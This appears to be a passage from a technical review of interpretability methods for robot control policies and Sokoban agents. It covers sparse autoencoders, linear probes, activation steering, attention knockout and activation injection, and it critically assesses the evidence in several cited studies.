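Language-model researchers often judge an SAE by its reconstruction error. Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy still works when that error is low. They trained one set of SAEs on individual tokens and another on the average over all tokens, then replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the policy ran. The SAEs trained on averages put the same vector at every position. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over layers.

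| Policy | Unmodified | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, action network | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

In π0.5, the averaged SAE almost always made the robot fail, although its reconstructions preserved more than 95% of the variance. The SAE had learned to reconstruct the average across action tokens, so its error didn't measure the differences between them. Suppose one unit has a value of 5 at the first action token, 1 at the last, and an average of 3. An SAE that returns exactly 3 has no error, but writing 3 to both positions removes the difference between them. The 50 tokens in π0.5's expert represent successive moments of movement, so the robot loses the distinction between reaching for an object and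 letting it go.

The error on separate tokens didn't predict success either. X-VLA had a normalised error of 0.008, and its success rate fell by 45 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT had a larger error, 0.072, but its success rate fell by 15 points. Squared error, like CKA, can miss damage to a direction that hardly varies but the robot depends on. Success fell more on long tasks than on short ones, as expected if errors compound. With separate tokens, π0.5 lost 16 points on LIBERO-10 and 3 on LIBERO-Spatial.

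How a policy outputs its actions also affects how much error it can tolerate. Grant and colleagues inserted SAEs into the original OpenVLA and got 0% success at every layer except the last. Jin and colleagues had a similar result at one middle layer. OpenVLA-OFT has the same kind of backbone but outputs continuous actions, so an error can't make it pick the wrong action bin, as it can in the original.

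The finding that some models tolerate averaging may depend on where the activations were edited. Averaging may have had little effect on SmolVLA because the researchers' hooks reached only the feed-forward block's output. In π0.5's backbone, averaging caused total failure up to layer 12 but left success at 60% to 85% in the last four layers. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that late backbone activations vary little by position. It could also mean that little of the network still uses them, since steering the last layer had no effect.

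How much averaging a policy tolerates also depends on which signal is being studied. X-VLA worked with averaged reconstructions in the main test. In another test, the researchers removed the instruction and added its effect back to the activations at layer 0. The robot then reached its goal in 54 of 90 runs with the SAE that processed each token separately, but in only 2 of 90 when both the SAE and the added signal were averaged.

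A third set of SAEs had an extra training term that made features at neighbouring time steps more alike. In π0.5, the term raised the cosine similarity between neighbouring steps from 0.86 to 0.997, but success fell from 81% to 71%. All five policies did worse with this term than with ordinary separate-token SAEs. Smooth features are easier to plot, but a policy has to distinguish one moment from the next. Grant and colleagues tried the term at only one strength, and a weaker one might do less harm.

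How the analyst writes the result back also matters. A residual write-back adds only the change that an edit makes:

h ← h + Wᵀ(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited version of z. Whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in the activation. Grant and colleagues report that a residual write-back eliminates the collapse from averaging in OpenVLA-OFT. They also list GR00T and X-VLA, though neither collapsed in the results above.

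Under this formula, an unedited z changes nothing, so a successful run is little evidence about the SAE. Replacement is the stricter test of whether the features contain what the policy needs, while a residual write-back is safer for editing a feature. Analysts who plan to interpret an SAE can run both and report the success rate under replacement alongside the reconstruction error.

### Features with more than one dimension

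Each SAE feature is a single direction with a strength, which suits a property that varies in degree, such as closeness to the destination. A circular property, such as the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis, needs two directions, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine.

If a policy uses two directions to encode an angle as a point on a circle, steering along only one of them can move the point off the circle. For example, an angle of 60° has the coordinates (0.50, 0.87). Adding 1 along the first direction gives (1.50, 0.87), which points to 30° but lies 1.73 from the centre instead of 1. The policy may never have produced an activation like that. Changing both coordinates can move the point to (0.87, 0.50), which is at 30° and still 1 from the centre.

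*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) looks for multi-dimensional features in large robot policies. Each feature is a small group of directions whose values together describe one property. Such a feature is harder to name than a single direction because its axes can usually be rotated without changing what it represents, so an individual axis need not mean anything. A group of four directions will also reconstruct activations better than one direction simply because it has more numbers to adjust. A fair comparison with an ordinary SAE would therefore use the same total number of active dimensions for both methods and test which one changes the robot's movement more precisely.

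## Testing whether the policy uses what a probe finds

A probe can read the basket's position accurately from a layer even if the policy doesn't use that position to move the arm, because later layers don't use everything in earlier ones. Even if the policy does use the position, the probe may read a different copy of it. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that stores the same property in two neurons. If the probe reads neuron A and later layers use neuron B, the probe will be accurate, but editing neuron A will not affect the output.

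Tucker and colleagues used probes to give agents information they could not observe. They trained simulated cars to cross a junction, and the cars collided in less than 1% of runs. When the researchers made one car unable to detect others nearby, only 86% of runs finished without a collision. They then edited that car's activations until a probe indicated that another car was next to the junction, and they report that such edits can prevent crashes.

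Randomly switching off inputs while training the probe keeps it from depending on a single copy of a duplicated unit. In an image classifier, edits with ordinary probes raised accuracy from 51% to 53%, and edits with probes trained this way raised it to 54%. At the junction, training the probe this way made no significant difference. Ridge regression also helps, because its penalty is smallest when identical units share the weight equally. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights is the same however they share it, so the probe may put all the weight on a copy that the policy doesn't use.

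### Editing along the probe's direction

To raise the reading of a linear probe, ŷ = w·x + b, by an amount c, the analyst replaces the activation x during a run:

x ← x + cw/‖w‖²

The rest of the network then computes an action from the edited activation. The analyst compares this action with the one the unedited network produces from the same observation and random noise.

Any large edit may disturb a policy, so the analyst also needs to try edits of the same length in random directions. In a layer of 4,096 units, the cosine between a random direction and w is typically about 1/64, so a random edit changes the probe's reading only about 1.6% as much as an edit along w. If both edits move the robot equally far, the effect comes from the disturbance, not from the property the probe predicts.

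This comparison needs more than one random direction. If the probe's direction has a larger effect than 19 random ones, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Random directions can also be a weak control, because activations may hardly vary along most of them and later layers may hardly respond to them. The direction of a probe for an unrelated quantity is a stricter control. On a real robot arm, Grant and colleagues replayed activations recorded during another task and used a random direction as a control. The arm switched to that task in 26 of 26 runs in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another, but never with a random direction or without an edit.

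The analyst can also remove the variation along w instead of raising the reading, for instance by setting every reading to its average. This tests whether the policy needs that direction. Grant and colleagues describe removing the directions of their action probes to check whether those directions are causal. If the policy also encodes the same information elsewhere, removal may change nothing even though the policy uses the property.

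A probe's direction can also differ from the direction in which activations change when the property it reads changes. For example, unit 1 might record a can's height plus the brightness of the scene, while unit 2 records brightness alone. A probe recovers the height by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, so w = (1, −1). Editing the activation along w to raise the reading by 2 adds (1, −1), but actually raising the can by 2 units would add (2, 0). The edited activation therefore represents a can 2 units higher in a scene 1 unit darker. Adding the difference between the average activations for high and low cans avoids this side effect, as long as average brightness is the same in both groups.

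### Three effects that an edit can have

An edit can change the probe's reading, the policy's next action, or the behaviour the robot completes. Papers sometimes report one of these changes as if it proved the others.

Because the analyst chooses the edit to change the probe's reading at the edited layer, the reading is informative only at a later layer or time step, where any change depends on the network carrying the edit forward.

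A change in the next action shows that later layers respond to the edit, but it doesn't show where the robot will end up, because the edit also changes the next observation and the policy may correct for it. For example, a policy might correct 20% of the arm's height error at each step. An edit that lowers every command by 0.5 centimetres would put the arm 25 centimetres too low after 50 steps without correction. With correction, the arm settles 2.5 centimetres too low, where the policy's upward correction of 0.5 centimetres per step cancels the edit.

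Feedback can also amplify the effect of a small change, as it did with OpenVLA's SAE reconstructions, so supporting a claim about completed behaviour requires full rollouts with the edit in place.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Two research groups have analysed agents built on the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that learns by reinforcement learning and has no explicit model of the game. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move. Each layer keeps a separate set of numbers for every square of the board, so an analyst can edit the information about one square without changing the others.

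In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call a plan causally represented if a simple model can predict future actions from the network's current state and if editing that state changes the actions to match the new prediction.

They trained probes to predict several parts of a plan. The box-direction probe predicts, for each square, which way the next box on that square will move. The agent-direction probe does the same for the agent. Two others predict the next box the agent will push and the next target it will fill. For each probe, they edited the activations to raise the reading for a chosen move to a set level. They tried several levels and kept the best. Levels that were too high made the agent act randomly, and levels that were too low had no effect.

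The table gives percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the probe finds). The average effect is the share of edits after which the agent acted in line with the edit.

| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
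| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe predicts slightly better than the agent-direction probe, but edits along it have less effect. Its F1 is only 12 points below the box-direction probe's, but the average effect of edits along it is about a ninth as large.

Taufeeque and colleagues calculated the best-case effect because the agent seemed not to follow edits that would push a box into a dead end. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious dead end. But three attempts give an edit more chances to succeed. If each attempt independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other probes, close to their best-case figures. The best-case figures are therefore weak evidence that dead ends explain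 the failures.

The table has no random-direction control. The three weaker probes partly serve as one, because using them to edit the same network usually fails to produce the intended move.

The agent also tended to drop a plan that the researchers had imposed. In a nearly empty level, they used the box-direction probe to steer its first four moves. When they stopped steering, the agent found a shorter route and followed it instead. They suggest this happened because they had edited only the current square, so the network's information about other squares contradicted the imposed plan.

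Another of their probes illustrates how a high score could mislead. It recovered the network's own estimate of future reward with an R² of 0.977 to 0.997, depending on the layer, but the researchers suspect that it was indirectly counting the squares the agent would still visit. The agent receives a small penalty for every step, so this count almost determines the future reward.

### Making the agent take the longer route

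Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether edits to a plan change how an agent solves a whole level. They trained their own DRC agent and fitted two kinds of probe to each square. One predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can also predict that this will never happen. Each probe has only 160 weights, and both kinds did much better than probes trained on the raw board.

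The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent to walk to the boxes (half the levels) or for it to push one box to a target (the other half). At every step, they added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route. They also added the direction of travel for the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random directions of similar length. The figures are again percentages, with standard deviations over five probes.

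| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

Random edits also had a considerable effect. The agent normally takes the short route, and disturbing the squares on it may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The effect also varied enormously between random directions. For the agent's route at layer 3, they worked in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one of the five directions worked in about 70% of levels or more. Anyone who had tested only that direction would have concluded that the probe's direction was hardly better than a random one. The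 box's route at layer 3 gives the clearest evidence, because the probe's direction worked in 80.6% of levels and random directions in 4.1%.

Each half of the test contained 200 levels, but the researchers made them by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs, so the evidence is closer to 25 independent tests than to 200.

Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan a few steps after an edit. In their examples, the plan had switched to the long route, which suggests that the edit changed the plan as well as the moves. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time before its first move around the time the probes became accurate. This is consistent with the agent using these representations to plan, but the two changes could have occurred together without one causing the other.

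Edits to the agent's direction worked over 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues and 7% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues, but the two groups used different networks and tests. Bush and colleagues edited many squares at once in levels with two workable routes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square in hard levels and checked for one particular move. In a simple level with two equally good paths, however, their agent consistently followed the path they chose with the agent-direction probe. They propose that the agent prioritizes its plan for the boxes and relies on its plan for its own movement when the box plan doesn't determine its path.

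### What does not carry over from puzzles to motor control

These studies show that a reinforcement learning agent can represent a plan and act on it in Sokoban. Sokoban is a discrete puzzle, and several of its features make the test easier, so the results don't establish that a walking controller or a robot arm does the same.

The agent has four moves, each with an exact result, so a small disturbance that doesn't change which move it chooses has no effect on the board. A robot's commands are continuous, so the same disturbance might shift the gripper by a few millimetres, and these shifts could add up over a rollout.

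The DRC network also stores the information about each square at a known position, which let Bush and colleagues target one square. The can has no fixed position in a VLA because it appears in different image patches when it or the camera moves. An analyst who edits the average over all tokens cannot target one place on the table.

Labels are also harder to define for a robot arm than for Sokoban. After a Sokoban game, the analyst can read from the record which way each box left each square. An arm's path through space doesn't divide naturally into steps, so the analyst has to decide what counts as part of a plan.

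A Sokoban agent can also take extra time with little penalty, whereas a robot that has just lost its balance cannot wait. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level while its plan improved.

### The smallest edit that brings a reading into range

Buurmeijer and colleagues adapted the same kind of edit to VLAs. Their controller reads a probe at each step and changes the activation only if the reading lies outside a chosen range from ξ_min to ξ_max. The change u is the smallest one that brings the reading to the nearest limit:

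- u = (ξ_max − ŷ)w/‖w‖² if ŷ is above ξ_max
- u = (ξ_min − ŷ)w/‖w‖² if ŷ is below ξ_min
- u = 0 otherwise

For example, let w = (3, 4) and b = 0. An activation of (1, 2) gives a reading of 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. If the upper limit is 6, the reading has to fall by 5. Since ‖w‖² = 25, the change is −5/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). The new activation is (0.4, 1.2), which gives 1.2 + 4.8 = 6. This change has length 1. Lowering only the second number would also bring the reading to 6, but that number would have to fall by 1.25.

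A fixed edit, by contrast, shifts every reading by the same amount. If three activations give readings of 3, 7 and 11 and the target range is 4 to 6, subtracting 2 gives 1, 5 and 9. The average is now in the middle of the range, but only one reading is inside it. The controller changes the readings by +1, −1 and −5, which gives 4, 6 and 6, all within the range.

The probes read the average over all the backbone's tokens, so the controller adds u to every token. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest total change to the tokens that moves the average by u. This change may still disturb the policy more than necessary, because it also alters tokens that are unrelated to the property.

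Before running the controller in a closed loop, the researchers checked whether editing activations along the probes' directions changed the next action in π0 and π0-FAST. Stronger edits generally produced larger changes in all six continuous parts of the action, while the gripper command responded less regularly. The same edit had less effect in later layers, perhaps partly because activations there are larger, so the edit is relatively small.

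### Steering a robot arm with the controller

The closed-loop tests used π0.5 in LIBERO and on a real DROID arm. In one simulated test, the robot was supposed to lift an object either at most 10 centimetres or at least 20 while carrying it. The controller met these limits much more often than the unmodified policy did and still completed most tasks.

Changing the prompt had little effect. Steering with value vectors, the method of Häon and colleagues, met the upper limit in about 74% of runs and the lower limit in none. The researchers also tried rejection sampling, which generates several action chunks and picks one that meets the limit, if any does. Even with 100 candidates, it succeeded in less than 10% of runs and increased computing time by 583%, while the controller increased it by about 1%. Rejection sampling can only choose among motions that the policy already produces, so it helps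 little if acceptable ones are very rare.

Action clipping, which changes the commanded motion directly, also worked well. It needed tuning only for the lower limit, where it had to start raising the arm 4 centimetres before the arm reached the limit, because the arm can rise only so far in one step. For a simple geometric limit like this, there may be little reason to edit activations.

Clipping is harder to apply to choices such as where to grasp a mug, because no single number in the action represents "handle". The researchers tested four such choices. The preferred choices were to grasp a wine bottle by the base, which keeps it more stable, to grasp a full coffee mug by the handle, since a finger would go into the coffee at the rim, to choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender, and to choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven. The figures are the percentage of runs in which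 the robot made the preferred choice, from 100 simulated runs for the bottle and 50 real ones for each of the others.

| Method | Bottle by base | Mug by handle | Banana | Glass bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 28 | 14 | 52 | 48 |
| Prompting | 40 | 46 | 40 | 62 |
| Value vectors | 3 | 38 | 64 | 94 |
| Controller | 73 | 74 | 100 | 100 |

The controller did best in every test, but some of its leads are less certain. For the mug, it beat prompting by 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 46. For the glass bowl, it beat value vectors by only three runs out of 50, which could easily be chance. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The blender and oven tests measured only whether the robot handled the chosen object successfully, not whether it completed the task.

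The comparison does not include random edits of the same length. Random edits would be unlikely to produce 100% in both object tests, but they would be a useful control for the mug, because the policy may switch to the handle fairly easily. Prompting and value vectors both made handle grasps much more common.

It is also unclear what some of the directions represent. The researchers fitted the probes for the real arm to 50 runs of the unmodified policy, which grasped the mug by its handle in only seven. If those seven runs had something else in common, such as the angle of the mug, the probe could have learned that instead. In the blender test, swapping the banana and the fork would show whether the edit steers towards the banana or the position it originally occupied.

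The controller guarantees that the probe's reading will be in the chosen range, but not that the robot will behave as intended. In 26% of runs, the robot still grasped the mug by the rim. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee safety and could complement filters that guarantee limits on the actions themselves. The edit also has to come before the robot closes its gripper on the rim, because a later edit can't undo that choice.

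### Does a policy use the previous camera frame?

Some VLAs receive earlier camera frames as well as the current one, which could help when the gripper hides the can. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, tested whether such policies use the earlier frames. They mainly studied Octo-Small, a 27-million-parameter policy that receives the current and previous frames. They left its weights unchanged and used 250 pairs of frames from BridgeData V2.

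A probe on the activations of the previous frame's tokens recovered some of that frame's content, with an R² of up to 0.40. But consecutive frames are nearly identical. When the researchers removed the part of the previous frame's content that a probe could predict from the current frame, the best R² for decoding the rest was 0.019 across 81 probe configurations. Almost everything the probe had recovered about the previous frame was therefore also present in the current one. The researchers acknowledge that the policy might store more abstract information, such as its progress through the task, which this test would miss.

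To find out whether Octo uses the history, the experiment replaced the previous frame's activations at one layer with those from a different episode and measured how far the action moved. Octo generates actions from random noise, so the action moved by about 0.15 even when the replacement activations were identical to the originals. This amount was subtracted from every result. The test was run with the current frame visible and again with it completely black.

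| Layer | Shift with clear frame | Shift with black frame | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | 0.125 (0.085 to 0.168) |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.054 (0.028 to 0.079) |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 (−0.023 to 0.014) |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.008 (−0.005 to 0.020) |

Blurring or partly covering the current frame made no significant difference. Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses history only when it loses almost all of the current view, and that this dependence ends by the middle of the network.

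The results support the weaker conclusion that the action depends on the previous frame even with a clear view, and that a black frame increases this dependence by about a third. With a clear view, swapping the history at layer 0 still moved the action by 0.356. Some of the shift may just come from the conflict between the two frames, because the swapped frame came from a different scene.

The small effects in later layers don't show that the action is independent of the past either. By layer 6, the network may have copied information from the previous frame to other tokens, which the swap doesn't change. Subtracting the noise also makes small effects look smaller. If noise moves the action by 0.15 and the swap moves it by 0.10 in an unrelated direction, the total distance is √(0.15² + 0.10²), or about 0.18, and subtracting 0.15 leaves only 0.03. Using the same noise in both runs would avoid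 this problem. When the researchers instead blocked attention to the previous frame, they still found a small but significant difference between black and clear frames at layer 6 and beyond.

They also tested a probe that could tell with 100% accuracy whether a token belonged to the previous or the current frame. This may be easy if the network marks each frame's position in the sequence. When they edited the current frame's tokens along the probe's direction, the policy relied on its history no more than it did after an edit of the same length in a random direction.

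CronusVLA, a 0.5-billion-parameter model that summarises each past frame in a single vector, gave different results. It relied on history less when the current frame was black (0.036) than when it was clear (0.050). Inserting another episode's history also moved its action towards that episode's action, by 0.167 more than a random control did. The history in both models contained almost nothing that the current frame lacked, so a probe for that extra information would not have revealed the difference in how they used history.

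All of these tests used recorded images and measured only the next action. To test whether history affects whether the robot completes the task, researchers could black out the camera for a few steps as the gripper approaches the can, then compare how often the robot succeeds when given its own previous frame and when given one from another episode.

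## Finding out why a robot does not follow its instruction

A robot that has learned to put a bottle of ketchup in a basket may still pick up the ketchup when someone asks for the carton of milk next to it. The network may have lost the word "milk", or it may have kept the word without connecting it to the carton or to the arm's movement, and video of the failure looks the same in both cases.

### Naming a different object in the same scene

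Jiang and colleagues tested for this failure with target replacement, which changes only the object named in the instruction and keeps the scene and the robot's starting position fixed. Each LIBERO-Object scene has six objects to choose from, including the original target. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video. The table gives percentages of runs.

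| Policy and setting | Approached named object | Completed named task | Approached original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
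| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

All four policies succeed in at least 98% of LIBERO-Object runs with their original instructions, so an ordinary benchmark score does not reveal this problem. Every object named in the simulated test also appears in the training data, so unfamiliar objects can't explain it. The robot may never have grasped the milk from that particular spot before, but it rarely tried to in the test.

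The new word did have some effect on π0.5. About a fifth of its attempts at the original object failed (it started 86.5% and completed 69.5%), far more than with the original instruction. The word seems to have disturbed the movement without redirecting it.

It matters that the researchers recorded which object the arm approached. Grant and colleagues also changed object names, but they compared the gripper's final position, found no significant difference, and concluded that π0.5 doesn't use the name to decide where to go. But every task in LIBERO-Object ends at the basket, so the final position would be much the same even if the arm had picked up a different object each time.

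### Checking that the network still has the new word

Jiang and colleagues also corrupted instructions by replacing nouns at random or substituting an unrelated sentence. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5's success rate was 98.0% with the original instruction, 81.5% with nouns replaced and 11.7% with an unrelated sentence. The suite has ten tasks, all in one scene, so a policy that ignored the instruction and always did the same task would score 10%. With unrelated sentences, the four policies scored between 4.0% and 12.0%, so the instruction clearly affects what all of them do on this suite.

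Replacing nouns in the instruction with random ones barely lowered π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object, from 98.2% to 96.6%. This is weak evidence about whether π0.5 needs the target's name, because the test replaced only nouns on a list of 45 that omits ketchup, milk, soup, dressing and juice. For half of the suite's ten target objects, the instruction therefore kept the name and only the word "basket" changed.

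Their layer-by-layer readout applies the policy's own output layer to intermediate activations. Naming an object that was not in the scene changed the predicted action least, naming another visible object changed it more, and a random sentence changed it most. This could mean that the policy reacts more to "milk" when there is milk on the table, or that it reacts more to words it met during fine-tuning. The readout measures the squared distance between two predicted actions, so it shows how much the action changed but not whether it moved towards the milk. Measuring the change along the line from the ketchup to the milk would show whether it did.

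The main evidence that the policies encode the new target comes from linear probes, which Jiang and colleagues trained to identify the named object from the averaged instruction tokens of π0.5 and GR00T. They used their 60 simulated combinations of scene and target and 36 real ones. They describe the accuracy on held-out combinations as near the ceiling, both before and after fine-tuning, but don't say how many they held out.

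The probe was almost certain to score high, because the instruction tokens include the word "milk" and the rest of the sentence never changes. A probe on the input embeddings should do just as well. The result shows that the network doesn't erase the word, but it doesn't show that any layer connects the word with the carton.

Grant and colleagues' prompt classifier has the same weakness, because the kinds of prompt it distinguished (correct, empty, negated and others) already differ a great deal at the input. The paper claims over 99% accuracy for every policy that takes instructions, but its table of probe results lists a prompt score only for π0.5's backbone (99.3%).

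A probe on the action expert would help locate the error. If the expert's activations indicate the ketchup's position whichever object the instruction names, the wrong choice was made at or before the probed layer, and the analyst can look for its cause earlier in the network.

### Cutting connections with attention knockout

Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of token contributes to the action expert. For each token, they added up the vectors that attention passes from it to the action tokens, across all layers and heads, and measured the length of the sum. Instruction tokens supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot, which the researchers call a weak contribution. But an instruction has perhaps a dozen tokens, while two camera images have about 500, so on LIBERO each instruction token contributed far more than a typical image token.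 A small contribution can also determine what the robot should do, because two instructions may differ only in whether they name the milk or the ketchup.

Attention knockout tests a connection by removing it. A layer normally turns relevance scores into weights that add up to 1. Shi and colleagues add a mask M to the scores first:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

QKᵀ/√d contains the scores, and V contains the information that attention passes on. An entry of 0 in M keeps a connection, and −∞ blocks it. If an action token's scores are 2 for an instruction word and 1 for each of two image patches, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Blocking the word changes them to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so a knockout also makes the policy rely more on the remaining tokens.

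The researchers treat a policy's computation as two stages. The policy first processes the images and the instruction, then uses the result to generate actions. In π0.5, image and instruction tokens can attend to each other during the first stage. The table gives percentage success rates over 200 episodes per suite.

| Policy | Blocked connection | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
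| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Between images and instruction, first stage | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | From text to actions | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | From images to actions | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | Between images and instruction, and from text to actions | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | From images to text, first stage | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
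| OpenVLA | From text to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | From images to actions | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

Hiding the text from π0.5's action tokens made no difference on LIBERO-Goal, but when Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty prompt, its success rate on the same suite fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. Both results make sense if the instruction reaches the actions indirectly. During the first stage, the image tokens that show a plate can pick up from the instruction that the plate is the goal, so the action tokens then need to read only the image tokens.

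The second row of the table supports this explanation. When information was blocked between the image and instruction tokens, the action tokens could still get information directly from the instruction, but success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 11.5%, about what a policy would score by always doing the same task. General damage to the policy can't explain the whole drop, because success on LIBERO-Spatial was still 77.0% with the same block. The block applied in both directions, and blocking one direction at a time would show which one carries information about the goal.

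If language affects the actions only through these two routes, blocking both should have about the same effect as an empty prompt. The four suites rank in the same order under both conditions, but success is lower with the empty prompt. With both routes blocked, success was 10.5% on Goal, 46.0% on Object, 70.5% on Spatial and 71.5% on LIBERO-10. With the empty prompt, Grant and colleagues measured 5.8%, 31.6%, 55.0% and 56.6%. The empty prompt may do extra harm because it is unlike anything in the training data.

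On LIBERO-10, π0.5 succeeded in 71.5% of runs with both routes blocked, but in none when its action tokens could still read the text. The policy had more information in the runs that failed, so missing information can't explain the failures. A knockout can therefore make a policy fail even if the policy doesn't need the blocked information. Perhaps the instruction tokens developed unusual activations without the images, and reading them disrupted the action tokens.

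The drop to 39.0% on LIBERO-10 may also have little to do with the instruction. Hiding all text from the action tokens lowered π0.5's average over the four suites by 13.8 percentage points. Shi and colleagues report an average drop of 1.3 points from hiding only the instruction's own tokens. If both averages cover the same suites, most of the loss came from hiding the special tokens before and after the instruction.

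OpenVLA works differently because each token can read only earlier ones, and the image comes before the text. Its image tokens never receive the instruction, so the instruction can reach the action tokens only through the text tokens. Hiding the text tokens cut success to zero everywhere. Losing the instruction alone should do less damage, since a robot that always did the same task would still score about 10% on LIBERO-Goal. The text tokens probably also carry information about the image, which would explain how OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of LIBERO-Spatial runs when its action tokens couldn't read the image directly.

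### Restoring a goal without an instruction

Knockout tests whether a policy needs a connection. Grant and colleagues tested whether editing the backbone could supply a missing goal. They replaced each LIBERO-Goal instruction with filler words and edited the activations at the instruction's positions. They derived the edits from the difference in activations between earlier runs with the true instruction and runs with filler.

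With only filler in place of the instruction, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 runs. Adding a single direction at layer 2 of the backbone raised this to 113, compared with 139 for the true instruction. The effect depended on which direction was added, since a random direction of the same length led to only 6 completed runs and another task's direction to 2. Edits to the backbones of SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T also restored the goal, but the researchers found none that worked in OpenVLA-OFT.

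In π0.5, the edits failed at layers 9 and 13 in an initial test but later worked at layers 2 and 5. This fits the knockout results. By the middle layers, the image tokens may already contain information about the goal, so changing the instruction tokens comes too late.

On LIBERO-Goal, language controls which task π0.5 performs, acting through the backbone. The edits only restored tasks that the policy already performed in that scene, and the researchers didn't test them against a competing instruction. So we don't know whether a similar edit would make the arm pick up the milk in a scene that biases the policy toward the ketchup.

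### Writing one task's activations into another

Activation injection replaces much more of the computation. Grant and colleagues record a successful run of task A. They then run task B, and at every time step t they overwrite the activations H at chosen layers with those recorded at the same step of task A:

H_B,t ← H_A,t

In π0.5, they overwrite layers 16 and 17, the last two layers of the action expert, at all 50 action tokens. To see which task the arm follows, they compare its action a with the actions from unedited runs of both tasks:

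Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

A Δ above 0.05 counts as following A, and a Δ below −0.05 counts as following B. Values in between are ties, which the main results exclude. The second column of the table includes ties and counts any positive Δ as following A.

| Policy | Followed task A, ties excluded | Followed task A, ties included | What the second score compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | Actions |
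| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | Actions |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | Gripper velocity |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | Gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | Whole episodes |

The choice of score changes the ranking. In X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties, so its 99.8% score covers only the other 40%. With ties included, the score is 39.5% if the comparison uses actions and 52.8% if it uses gripper velocity. GR00T followed task A more than half the time by one measure and hardly ever by the other.

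Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower score to the way its layers alternate between reading from the backbone and processing the actions. But the reported scores may make the effect of architecture look larger than it is. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two experiments, one that injected activations into the action expert (78.6%) and one that injected them into the backbone (25.6%). The score for π0.5 comes from the expert alone, so 78.6% is the fairer comparison. The hooks in SmolVLA also replaced only the output of the feed-forward blocks, which left part of task B's activations in place.

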